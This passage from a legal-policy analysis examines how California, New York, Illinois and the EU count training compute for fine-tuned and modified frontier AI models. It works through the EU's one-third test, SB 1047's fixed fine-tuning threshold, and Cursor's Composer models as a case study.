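The wording is less clear about small updates. "Other material modifications" could mean that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning always count as material, or that they count only when they are material. Suppose the developer makes a thousand minor updates of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP each instead of one large one. Together they add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes the model from 9 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26. If only material updates count and each of these is too small to be material, the total stays at 9 × 10^25. Counting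 all of them is the more natural reading, since the sentence names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without a minimum size. It also stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by training in small steps.

California also handles new versions differently from the EU. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers details including the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates, must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. So compute adds up across versions, but the developer largely decides which versions need a new report.

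### Does a fine-tuner inherit the original run?

Suppose company A trains the tenfold model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unrelated company B then trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On one reading of SB 53, A's compute counts toward B's total, so B has trained a frontier model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. On the other, only the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that B used itself counts.

The wording of the frontier-model definition gives the inheritance reading some support. It refers to "the original training run" without specifying whose run, and to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the developer made it. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Orrick, summarises the total as the original run plus later modifications "applied to the model", without specifying who applies them. The summary is only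 one sentence long, so it is weak evidence on whether it matters who did the training.

The case for counting only B's own compute rests mainly on SB 53's definition of a "frontier developer", on whom the law's duties fall. A frontier developer must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the frontier-model definition requires. B has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that amount. On the natural reading of "the person has used", B is not a frontier developer, even if the model it produced is a frontier model.

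A supporter of inheritance can reply that B "used" the inherited compute in the legal sense, because the required amount refers back to the frontier-model definition, which includes the original run. On that reading, the extra clause would add almost nothing, because anyone who had finished training a frontier model would meet it automatically. It would still matter for a developer in the middle of training, whose model has not yet reached 10^26, which is presumably why it includes "intends to use". But the legislators could have covered unfinished training without mentioning how much computing power the person had used.

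The stated purpose of the bill also favours counting only B's compute. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill was aimed at developers who "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". The inheritance reading would extend it much further. If the original run took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, somebody who fine-tuned the model with 10^20 FLOP, which would take a single A100 about nine days, would become a frontier developer. The duties of a small frontier developer are fairly light, since it doesn't need a safety framework, but the fine-tuner would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents because of how much compute another company chose to use.

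The two readings give these results:

| Training | Total behind the final model | Counting only a company's own compute | Inheriting the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company uses 9 × 10^25, then 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | The company is a frontier developer | The company is a frontier developer |
| A uses 9 × 10^25, B adds 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Neither is | B is |
| A uses 1.5 × 10^26, B adds 10^20 | About 1.5 × 10^26 | A is | A and B both are |

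The second row is the weak point of the better-supported reading. The final model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but nobody has any duties under SB 53 because A and B each stayed below the threshold. If a single company had trained an identical model, it would have had to publish a transparency report. The inheritance reading closes this gap, but it also covers the person with one A100. The legislators could have avoided both results by setting a minimum amount of added training above which a modifier inherits the earlier compute, but they did not.

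The drafting history suggests a tentative explanation. The July analysis mentions neither the running total nor the clause about what "the person has used", while the September analysis includes the clause. Legislators may have wanted the running total to cover large developers that moved compute into post-training, and the clause to keep that total from covering everyone who fine-tunes an open model. If so, they probably weren't thinking about cases where two large companies each do a substantial part of the work.

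### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators copied California's definition of a frontier developer and its sentence on later training, so the same argument applies there. The governor signed the amended Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed a requirement of more than $100 million in compute costs and a separate rule for distilled models. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a definition of "person" that includes a group of persons acting in concert. If A and B had planned the two runs together, New York could treat them as one person that had used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but a stranger who downloads published weights is hardly acting in concert with the company that published them.

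The inheritance reading is stronger in Illinois than in the other two states. Illinois lawmakers kept California's sentence on later training but left out the clause about what the person has used. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the frontier-model definition. Those specifications expressly include the original run. B could still argue that it trained with only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but without the omitted clause it would lack its best argument from the text.

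For a time, Illinois lawmakers considered addressing modified models directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, contained two extra sentences. They provided that the original trainer was not the frontier developer of a version that an unaffiliated person had made, and that this person was a frontier developer if they met the definition's requirements "with respect to that modified or derivative version".

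These sentences would have relieved A of responsibility for B's version, but whether B was responsible would still have depended on whether A's compute counted towards the requirements. Both sentences are missing from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and from the definitions that Morrison Foerster reproduced after the governor signed the Act on July 6, 2026. Lawmakers may have rejected the idea or thought the sentences unnecessary. Without a stated reason, the removal is poor evidence for either.

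Official clarification could come from several places, but mostly as advice. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general redefine the covered developers by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which can propose a fix for the second row of the table but cannot adopt one. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend changes to the law in annual reports from 2028, though the Act's section on rulemaking authority may allow an earlier answer. The Illinois agency's first report is due by January 1, 2029, two years after the state's law takes effect.

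## When another company modifies a model: the European one-third test

The American laws leave it unclear whether a company that further trains someone else's model must count the earlier compute. The European Commission settles the matter with a one-third test for downstream modifiers, meaning those who change a model and are neither its original provider nor acting for that provider. A downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

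The European Commission set the one-third threshold in its July 2025 guidelines, not in the AI Act itself. The legislators acknowledged in Recital 97 of the Act that people may modify or fine-tune models into new ones, but did not specify when this makes the modifier a provider. The Commission's underlying standard is whether the modification leads to a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". This follows the Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules, under which a product that has had an important overhaul may count as new.

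The one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion" for a significant change, so a smaller modification could in principle make someone a provider, and a larger one might not. The criterion is in paragraph 63 of the guidelines, but their cross-references point to paragraph 60, apparently because the paragraphs were renumbered.

### Who modified the model?

Suppose company B trains Model A further. If B does this on behalf of Model A's developer, the compute counts toward the developer's running total for that model. If B downloads the weights and trains them for its own product, B is a downstream modifier and the one-third test applies.

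It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, an online interface to a model on the provider's servers. The customer chooses the training examples, but the provider runs the training and the customer may never hold the weights. The Commission assesses such cases individually. If the modifier is whoever controls the weights, the provider is the modifier and the one-third test doesn't apply. That would change if the customer could take the finished weights away.

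### Comparing the two amounts

B then needs to know how much compute its modification used and how much went into the original model. It uses the narrow count for both if the model is an ordinary general-purpose model, and the cumulative count if the model has systemic risk.

The uncertainty over whether the narrow count includes reinforcement-learning rollouts therefore also affects this test. Suppose B uses 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to update Model A's weights and another 8 × 10^23 to generate the rollouts. Model A's original run took 9 × 10^24, so the ratio is 0.27 without the rollouts and 0.36 with them, and B passes the one-third threshold and becomes a provider only if the rollouts count.

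With plain training on text, the calculation is simpler than it looks. If the original run used D tokens, the modification uses d tokens, and the model has P parameters throughout, the ratio is

6Pd / 6PD = d / D.

The parameter counts cancel out, leaving the ratio of training tokens. In the running example, B trains Model A on 3.3 trillion tokens after an original run of 15 trillion, so the ratio is 0.22.

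B may still have trouble finding out how much compute the original run used. According to the European Commission's general FAQ, a provider's technical documentation for the authorities covers computational resources. For the separate documentation given to companies that build on the model, the FAQ lists intended tasks, technical integration, inputs and outputs, and training data, but not compute. B may therefore have to ask the provider for the figure or estimate it.

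If B can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise:

| Original model | Amount B must exceed if it has a figure for the original | Amount B must exceed if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
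| A systemic-risk model, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback is nearly always stricter, because most original models used more compute than the threshold for their tier. For Model A, it is 90 times stricter. B's extra 2 × 10^24 FLOP is below a third of the original run but 60 times the fallback amount, so Model A's developer could turn B into a provider just by keeping its training figures secret.

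This should be rare with open models, because developers often publish the parameter and token counts, which are enough for an estimate. Compute is harder to estimate for closed models, but few outsiders can do much training on a model whose weights they don't have.

### How much estimation error matters

The Commission's 30% error margin applies to both estimates, and the errors can compound when the test divides one by the other. Suppose B reports a ratio of 0.30, just under the limit:

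- If B's own compute is 30% lower than reported and the original's is 30% higher, the true ratio is 0.30 × 0.7/1.3 ≈ 0.16.
- If the errors run the other way, it is 0.30 × 1.3/0.7 ≈ 0.56.

By the same calculation, B can be sure it is under one-third only if the reported ratio is below about 0.18, and sure it is over one-third only if the ratio is above about 0.62. Model A's ratio of 0.22 falls between the two, and with estimates of this quality the true figure could be anything from 0.12 to 0.41.

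These are worst cases. If B estimates both amounts of compute from tokens and parameters, an error in the parameter count cancels out of the ratio. The errors are more likely to compound if B estimates its own reinforcement learning compute from chip-hours and takes the original figure from someone else's announcement. The Commission expects companies to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, but it has no rule for a ratio that could be above or below one third.

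### Why a third of the original?

The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model enough that regulators and companies building on it need new information. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. For systemic-risk models, the original provider also can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks, so it can't cover them in its own assessment.

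These reasons support having a threshold, but they would fit a quarter or a half equally well. The guidelines contain no experiment or calculation that leads to a third.

The argument for a relative test is that it accounts for the size of the model being modified. Training on a given dataset takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so under a fixed limit, a company could become a provider by using a dataset to modify a large model but not by using the same dataset to modify a small one.

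But the ratio creates a different inequality, because the threshold depends on how much data the original developer used. The Commission's annex includes a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens and another with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion. A third of the data is 12 trillion tokens for the first model and 4 trillion for the second. A company that trained each model on 5 trillion more tokens would become a provider for the second but not the first. A plausible defence, though not the Commission's, is that the same additional training changes a model less if it was originally trained on more text.

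The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to qualify as they use more compute.

### What a new provider has to do

If the result is an ordinary general-purpose model, B's duties are limited to what it changed. Its technical documentation covers the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it added. If B is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The exemptions for free and open-source models can remove the documentation and representative duties, but B would still need the copyright policy and the summary.

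B's duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that B's version does too. B must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission does not say that B can limit these duties to the effects of its own training, and those effects would often be hard to separate from what the original model could already do.

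B can probably contest the presumption when it notifies, as any other provider can. For example, it might have specialised the model so narrowly that the model is no longer among the most advanced.

B may also have less time to comply than the original provider. The grace period for older models, which runs until August 2027, covers a model's whole lifecycle, but that lifecycle includes only work done by the original provider or on its behalf. If B modifies such a model in 2026 and crosses the one-third threshold, B seems to be placing a new model on the market, which gets no grace period.

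### The gap just below 10^25

In the running example, B's modification used 22% as much compute as the original model's training. This is less than one third, so B is not a provider under the indicative test. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train in total, which is above the EU's upper threshold. Model A's developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and B's training is not part of Model A's lifecycle, so nobody appears to have a duty to notify the Commission.

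To find when a single modification can do this, let O be the original compute and M the modification, with O no greater than 10^25. B stays within the test if M is at most O/3. The total is then at most O + O/3, so it can exceed 10^25 only if

(4/3) × O > 10^25, which means O > 7.5 × 10^24.

The gap therefore exists for original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the largest combined total that can fall within it is about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. For Model A, any addition of more than 10^24 and up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP falls in the gap.

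With a smaller original model, any modification large enough to pass 10^25 also exceeds a third. B is then a provider, and since the Commission counts the compute behind any weights a provider starts from, B's total includes the original run. Some examples:

| Original run | B adds | Ratio | Total | Result under the indicative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 0.50 | 1.05 × 10^25 | B is a provider, with systemic-risk duties |
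| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 0.22 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Nobody has systemic-risk duties |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 0.39 | 1.25 × 10^25 | B is a provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 0.17 | 1.4 × 10^25 | The original provider has them for its own model, B has none |

The guidelines seem to imply that only the model in the first row is regulated as a systemic-risk model, even though the one in the second row took more compute. The Commission may read them differently, and its general FAQ doesn't discuss the case. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes another FAQ, from the AI Office, with a section on models that another actor has modified. That section would be the natural place for an official answer.

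The Commission could close the gap in an individual case by finding that B's training led to a significant change even though it used less than a third of the original model's training compute. It might argue that a model's systemic risk has changed significantly if its compute has crossed the threshold above which the law presumes such risk. B would answer that a 22% increase in compute is modest and that the threshold is only a rough guide to ability.

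The wording helps B somewhat. The Commission says that a model below the 10^23 threshold may, in exceptional cases, still count as general-purpose. It says nothing similar about modifications below a third, and its FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. But the formal standard is significant change, and the guidelines require a case-by-case assessment. If tests showed that B's version was far more capable than Model A, the Commission would have a good case for treating B as a provider.

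The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk whatever its compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, and designation doesn't make B a provider. To impose them on B, the Commission would still have to show that B's modification was significant, or that B was a provider for some other reason.

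B's use of its own brand might be such a reason. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, draws on the Blue Guide to suggest that a licensee who markets a modified model under its own name could be responsible for it even below the one-third threshold. That would close most of the gap, because companies usually rename models they modify. But it would also make anyone who renamed a lightly tuned model a provider, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that modifiers become providers "only if" the change is significant.

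So the Commission could probably regulate B's model, but it would have to find it first. The notification duty is meant to make that search unnecessary.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, a coding-software company, has released enough information about two of its models to apply the test roughly. Both are modified versions of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

The original figure has to come from an estimate. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot trained its predecessor on 15 trillion tokens, continued for about 15 trillion more, and added a stage of roughly 0.7 trillion for long documents. The design-based formula gives

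6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.07 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about 6 × 10^24, not counting reinforcement learning. A third of that is 2 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 is also below the range where the gap exists, unless the missing reinforcement learning added a quarter or more.

In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share of the newer model's compute at 85%.

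| Model | Base model's share of compute | Added compute ÷ original compute | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | about 3 | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | about 5.7 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Composer 2 exceeds the one-third threshold by a factor of 9 and Composer 2.5 by a factor of 17. Each model's total training compute also exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If Cursor offers these models in the EU and they are general-purpose, it is presumably the provider of models with systemic risk, even though the model it started from appears to be below the 10^25 threshold.

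Cursor doesn't say whether its percentages measure operations, chip-hours or money. If they measure chip-hours, the ratios may be too high, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If the chips reached 30% of peak speed during Moonshot's training and only 10% during all of Cursor's, the ratios would fall to about 1 and 1.9, and the totals to 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^25. Both ratios would still exceed one third, and both totals would exceed 10^25, though Composer 2's only narrowly. Cursor also trained with very low-precision numbers on recent Nvidia chips, so a chip-hour of its training may have contained more operations than one of Moonshot's.

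It is also fairly easy to tell who modified the model here. Cursor is the natural candidate because it was training its own product and decided what the weights became, even though it used Kimi through a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI. Moonshot described this arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership in a post quoted by Willison (2026). According to Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor ran the training on its own software and updated all the parameters. It then sent the changes to Fireworks, whose servers generated the rollouts.

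Cursor's best defence would be that Composer is not a general-purpose model. The Commission exempts models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, and Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding. But the Commission counts code as text, and Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans, searches the web and runs commands on a computer. That looks much broader than transcription. If this defence succeeded, the result would be slightly odd, because Cursor would have changed the model's generality so much that the general-purpose rules no longer applied.

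The benchmark results suggest that the change was significant, but mainly in the abilities Cursor cared about:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, the company's own test | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, fixing software bugs | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Cursor ran all of these tests in its own setup. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi on the last one, which would mean almost no improvement. Three times the original compute produced a very large gain on one benchmark and possibly a negligible one on another, so a regulator's view of the change would depend on which test it used.

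To apply the test, outsiders also need to know that a model is a modification. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* notes that Cursor's launch post of March 19, 2026 didn't identify Kimi as the base model. Robinson disclosed the base model's share the next day, and Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Llama 3 405B, is at the other extreme. Its preference-training stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, while a third of Llama's pre-training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rest of AllenAI's training would have had to be some 25,000 times larger than this stage to reach the threshold. Even large estimation errors don't change the result in cases this far from the threshold, but they will matter more if companies start making modifications that fall between Tülu and Composer.

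### Is it the right test?

A third of a large model's training compute is a lot. A company could train Llama 3 405B with another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and remain below the one-third threshold, although a new model trained with that amount would be presumed to carry systemic risk. This criticism seems right for models of this size, even though the Commission could reply that Meta is already responsible for assessing the original. The Commission holds large modifiers responsible because the original provider can't foresee what they will do, and Meta could hardly foresee the effects of that much training on another company's data. Capping the limit at the fallback amount of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for every systemic-risk model would largely address the criticism.

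The ratio also gives modifiers an incentive to start with a more heavily trained model. If B uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the modification, it becomes a provider when the original model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but not when it was trained with 9.5 × 10^24. B therefore has fewer duties in the second case, even though the total compute is higher (1.25 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25).

At the bottom end, the limit can look too low. A cluster of 64 H100 chips running at 40% utilisation performs 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days, which is within reach of a small company. There are also many models to start from. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission answers that an ordinary modifier only has to document its own changes, which is a reasonable burden for somebody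 who has added a third to a model's training. That answer is weaker when the fallback applies, because B would reach the limit with 0.4% of the original compute if Model A's figures were secret.

A more basic objection is that compute can be a poor guide to changes in risk. A short fine-tune might train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The significant-change standard covers this in principle, because it includes changes in systemic risk. But compute is the only thing the Commission tells modifiers to measure, and a modifier far below one-third has little reason to check whether risk has changed. Catching such cases would require testing the modified model's behaviour.

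Orrick also notes that the Commission doesn't say whether a modifier's successive changes add up towards the one-third threshold, or who must update a model's documentation after a change below it. The firm therefore advises companies to track their successive changes. On documentation, it interprets the Commission's silence as leaving the original provider responsible, even though modifiers have no duty to tell the provider anything.

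The firm suggests that providers could use contracts to require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and cover any fines they cause. This may work for commercial licences, but it is much harder for open models, because restricting who may modify or redistribute a model can make the provider lose its open-source exemptions. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms in open-source licences, but it is unclear whether a reporting duty would qualify. Providers that publish their weights also often do not know who is modifying them.

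### Revision and enforcement

The European Commission can amend or withdraw its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and it says its approach to modifiers may change as technology and the market evolve. There is no good evidence that it amended or withdrew them in 2026. In May 2026, the guidelines' web page listed only the original version of July 18, 2025. A legal update from Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026, but the year appears to be a mistake because the day and month match the original.

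Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright at leading developers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

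The Commission then turned to incidents involving AI agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned in September that the Commission could restrict or even recall models "in extreme cases". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

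These disputes are about what the original developers did, so modifiers can learn little from them about the one-third test. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether they meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. For a company like Cursor, that check includes the one-third test. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, so it could learn of modified models even when nobody has notified it.

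## SB 1047's fixed amount for fine-tuned models

A year before the European Commission settled on one third, California's legislators chose a fixed amount in their bill, SB 1047. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune one of the largest models would have become responsible for the result, however much compute the original developer had used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no agency or court ever applied it. But the bill did specify when a fine-tuner takes over responsibility for a model, which SB 53 does not.

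### Covered models and derivatives

The duties in SB 1047 applied to developers of "covered models". In the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), there were two ways to make one:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million
- fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million

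Developers would have estimated these costs from average cloud prices when the training or fine-tuning started. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

A smaller fine-tune produced a "covered model derivative". So did copying the weights unchanged, combining the model with other software, or making post-training changes other than fine-tuning, such as giving the model access to tools. A company that only made derivatives was not a "developer" and had no duties. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains this for anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

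The legislators seem to have made a mistake in defining derivatives. Read literally, the definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and also cost more than $10 million. *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, repeats both conditions. On that reading, a $5,000 fine-tune that removed a model's safeguards would have produced neither a covered model nor a derivative.

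The sponsors evidently meant something else, since their summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. A court could probably have corrected the mistake, because legislators instructed courts to construe the Act liberally. Even read literally, the Act required the original developer to test for risks from other people's modifications, including cheap fine-tuning.

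### Who answered for a derivative

Before releasing a covered model, its original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm, the developer could not release the model.

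The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages.

Some duties covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. These included reporting safety incidents within 72 hours and being able to shut the model down.

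The rule mattered most to companies that publish their models' weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the publisher can't inspect their training data or cut them off, as a company that offers fine-tuning only on its own servers can. The publisher also couldn't have used a licence to pass the liability on to them, because the bill would have voided such terms. Orrick's suggestion for Europe, that contracts require modifiers to cover any fines they cause, would therefore not have worked under the bill.

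Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that developers would respond by ceasing to release open-source models, which many smaller companies depend on. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents feared companies like Meta would close off their models. Mozilla (2024) published a letter that accepted safety as a shared responsibility but asked for it to be allocated proportionately.

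The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, points out that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute. The staff were not sure this was possible. They compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Fine-tuning with 30% of the original data would use about 20 million times that many tokens.

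Making a derivative carried no duties under the bill, so the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was wrong to argue that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence of the bill's reach, but their developers had trained them from scratch, so the 10^26 threshold applied. It was right that the fine-tuning rule had no cost condition at the time. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced one within two weeks.

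Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply to Lofgren, explains that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million and expensive overhauls of them. It does not directly address liability for misuse. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written four days later on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, addresses it more fully. After the amendments, a developer would not be liable if a malicious actor could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a common standard in negligence law.

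This only partly answers the objection. It protects a publisher whose model made little difference to the harm. But if a model is much better than anything else a malicious actor could get, and somebody cheaply removes its safeguards, the publisher would have to show that it took reasonable care before release. That would be difficult if its own tests had shown how easily the safeguards could be removed. The sponsors seem to have intended this, since developers had to plan for modifications by others. Lofgren's prediction was therefore plausible for the most capable open models, but much less so for the rest.

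### How the definition changed

Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) in February 2024. That version counted every modified copy of a model as a derivative, with the only exception being an "entirely independently trained" model. Somebody could have tripled a model's training compute, and the original developer would still have been responsible. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a person building on an existing model did not have to do anything, because all the requirements fell on the original developer.

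According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities had to pass on some of the burden by placing reasonable requirements on those who made derivatives.

The point at which a modified model stopped being a derivative moved several times:

| Version | A modified model was no longer a derivative if |
|---|---|
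| February 7 | never, unless its training was entirely independent |
| June 5 | the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute |
| July 3 | the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text, intended meaning | the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |

The June 5 text from the California Legislature therefore had a relative test, close to the one the Commission later chose. It also introduced the $100 million condition and removed a clause on models with similar performance. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the 25% test but wanted legislators to clarify that "fine-tuning" included further training in the style of pre-training. Otherwise, a company might have argued that its large second run was not fine-tuning.

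Later that month, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with the fixed amount. Its analysis gives no clear reason for the change. The same amendments closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto different hardware and claim an exemption for the copy, because the bill had exempted derivatives from most duties regardless of who owned them.

The California Legislature's July 3 text still had no cost condition for fine-tuning. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists only two later amended versions, from August 19 and 22, so one of them must have added the $10 million minimum. According to Calvin, the sponsors wanted a permanent minimum that no agency could lower. They also wanted each company to count only its own fine-tuning, because an open model may have received an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. The final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly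 and 30–9 in the Senate, according to Tech Policy Press.

### What 3 × 10^25 operations amounts to

The fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations, is 30% of an original run of 10^26 operations but 3% of a run of 10^27. It also covers less additional training data for a larger model. By the design-based formula, it is enough to train a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 5 trillion more tokens, or one with 10 trillion parameters on 500 billion more.

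Whether the $10 million condition matters depends on the price of compute. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and the condition makes no difference. It starts to matter once prices have fallen by two thirds. If prices fell by three quarters, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $7.5 million, and a fine-tuner would need more than 4 × 10^25 to become a developer. That is 40% of the compute used for a covered model trained earlier with 10^26 operations.

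New base models would also have become cheaper to train. At the lower price, a developer could have used up to 4 × 10^26 operations before spending more than $100 million, ten times the fine-tuner's 4 × 10^25. Falling prices would thus have turned the bill into a rule about spending, with thresholds of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning. Two identical models could also have had different legal status because one developer started training before prices fell. The committee's staff recognized part of this problem, which was that only the legislature could have lowered the dollar amount if models trained with 10^26 operations became cheap and proved dangerous.

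Cheap compute would have exposed another gap in the bill's wording. A fine-tune that used 3.5 × 10^25 operations and cost $8.75 million would have been too cheap to create a new covered model, but too large to count as a fine-tuned derivative. The practical reading in thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* is that any fine-tune costing less than $10 million stayed the original developer's responsibility. That reading fits the sponsors' aims better than it fits the text.

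### The tenfold Model A

In the tenfold version of the Model A example, company A trains the model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and company B adds 2 × 10^25. A's model is below 10^26, so it was never a covered model, and the fine-tuning rule doesn't apply. B's work doesn't count as "fine-tuning" either, because the bill defines the term as adjusting the weights of a covered model or its derivative.

B's version could be a covered model only under the first rule, which applies to models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. It would exceed that threshold if "trained using" refers to the total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, that total would cost $110 million, so the version would also meet the cost condition.

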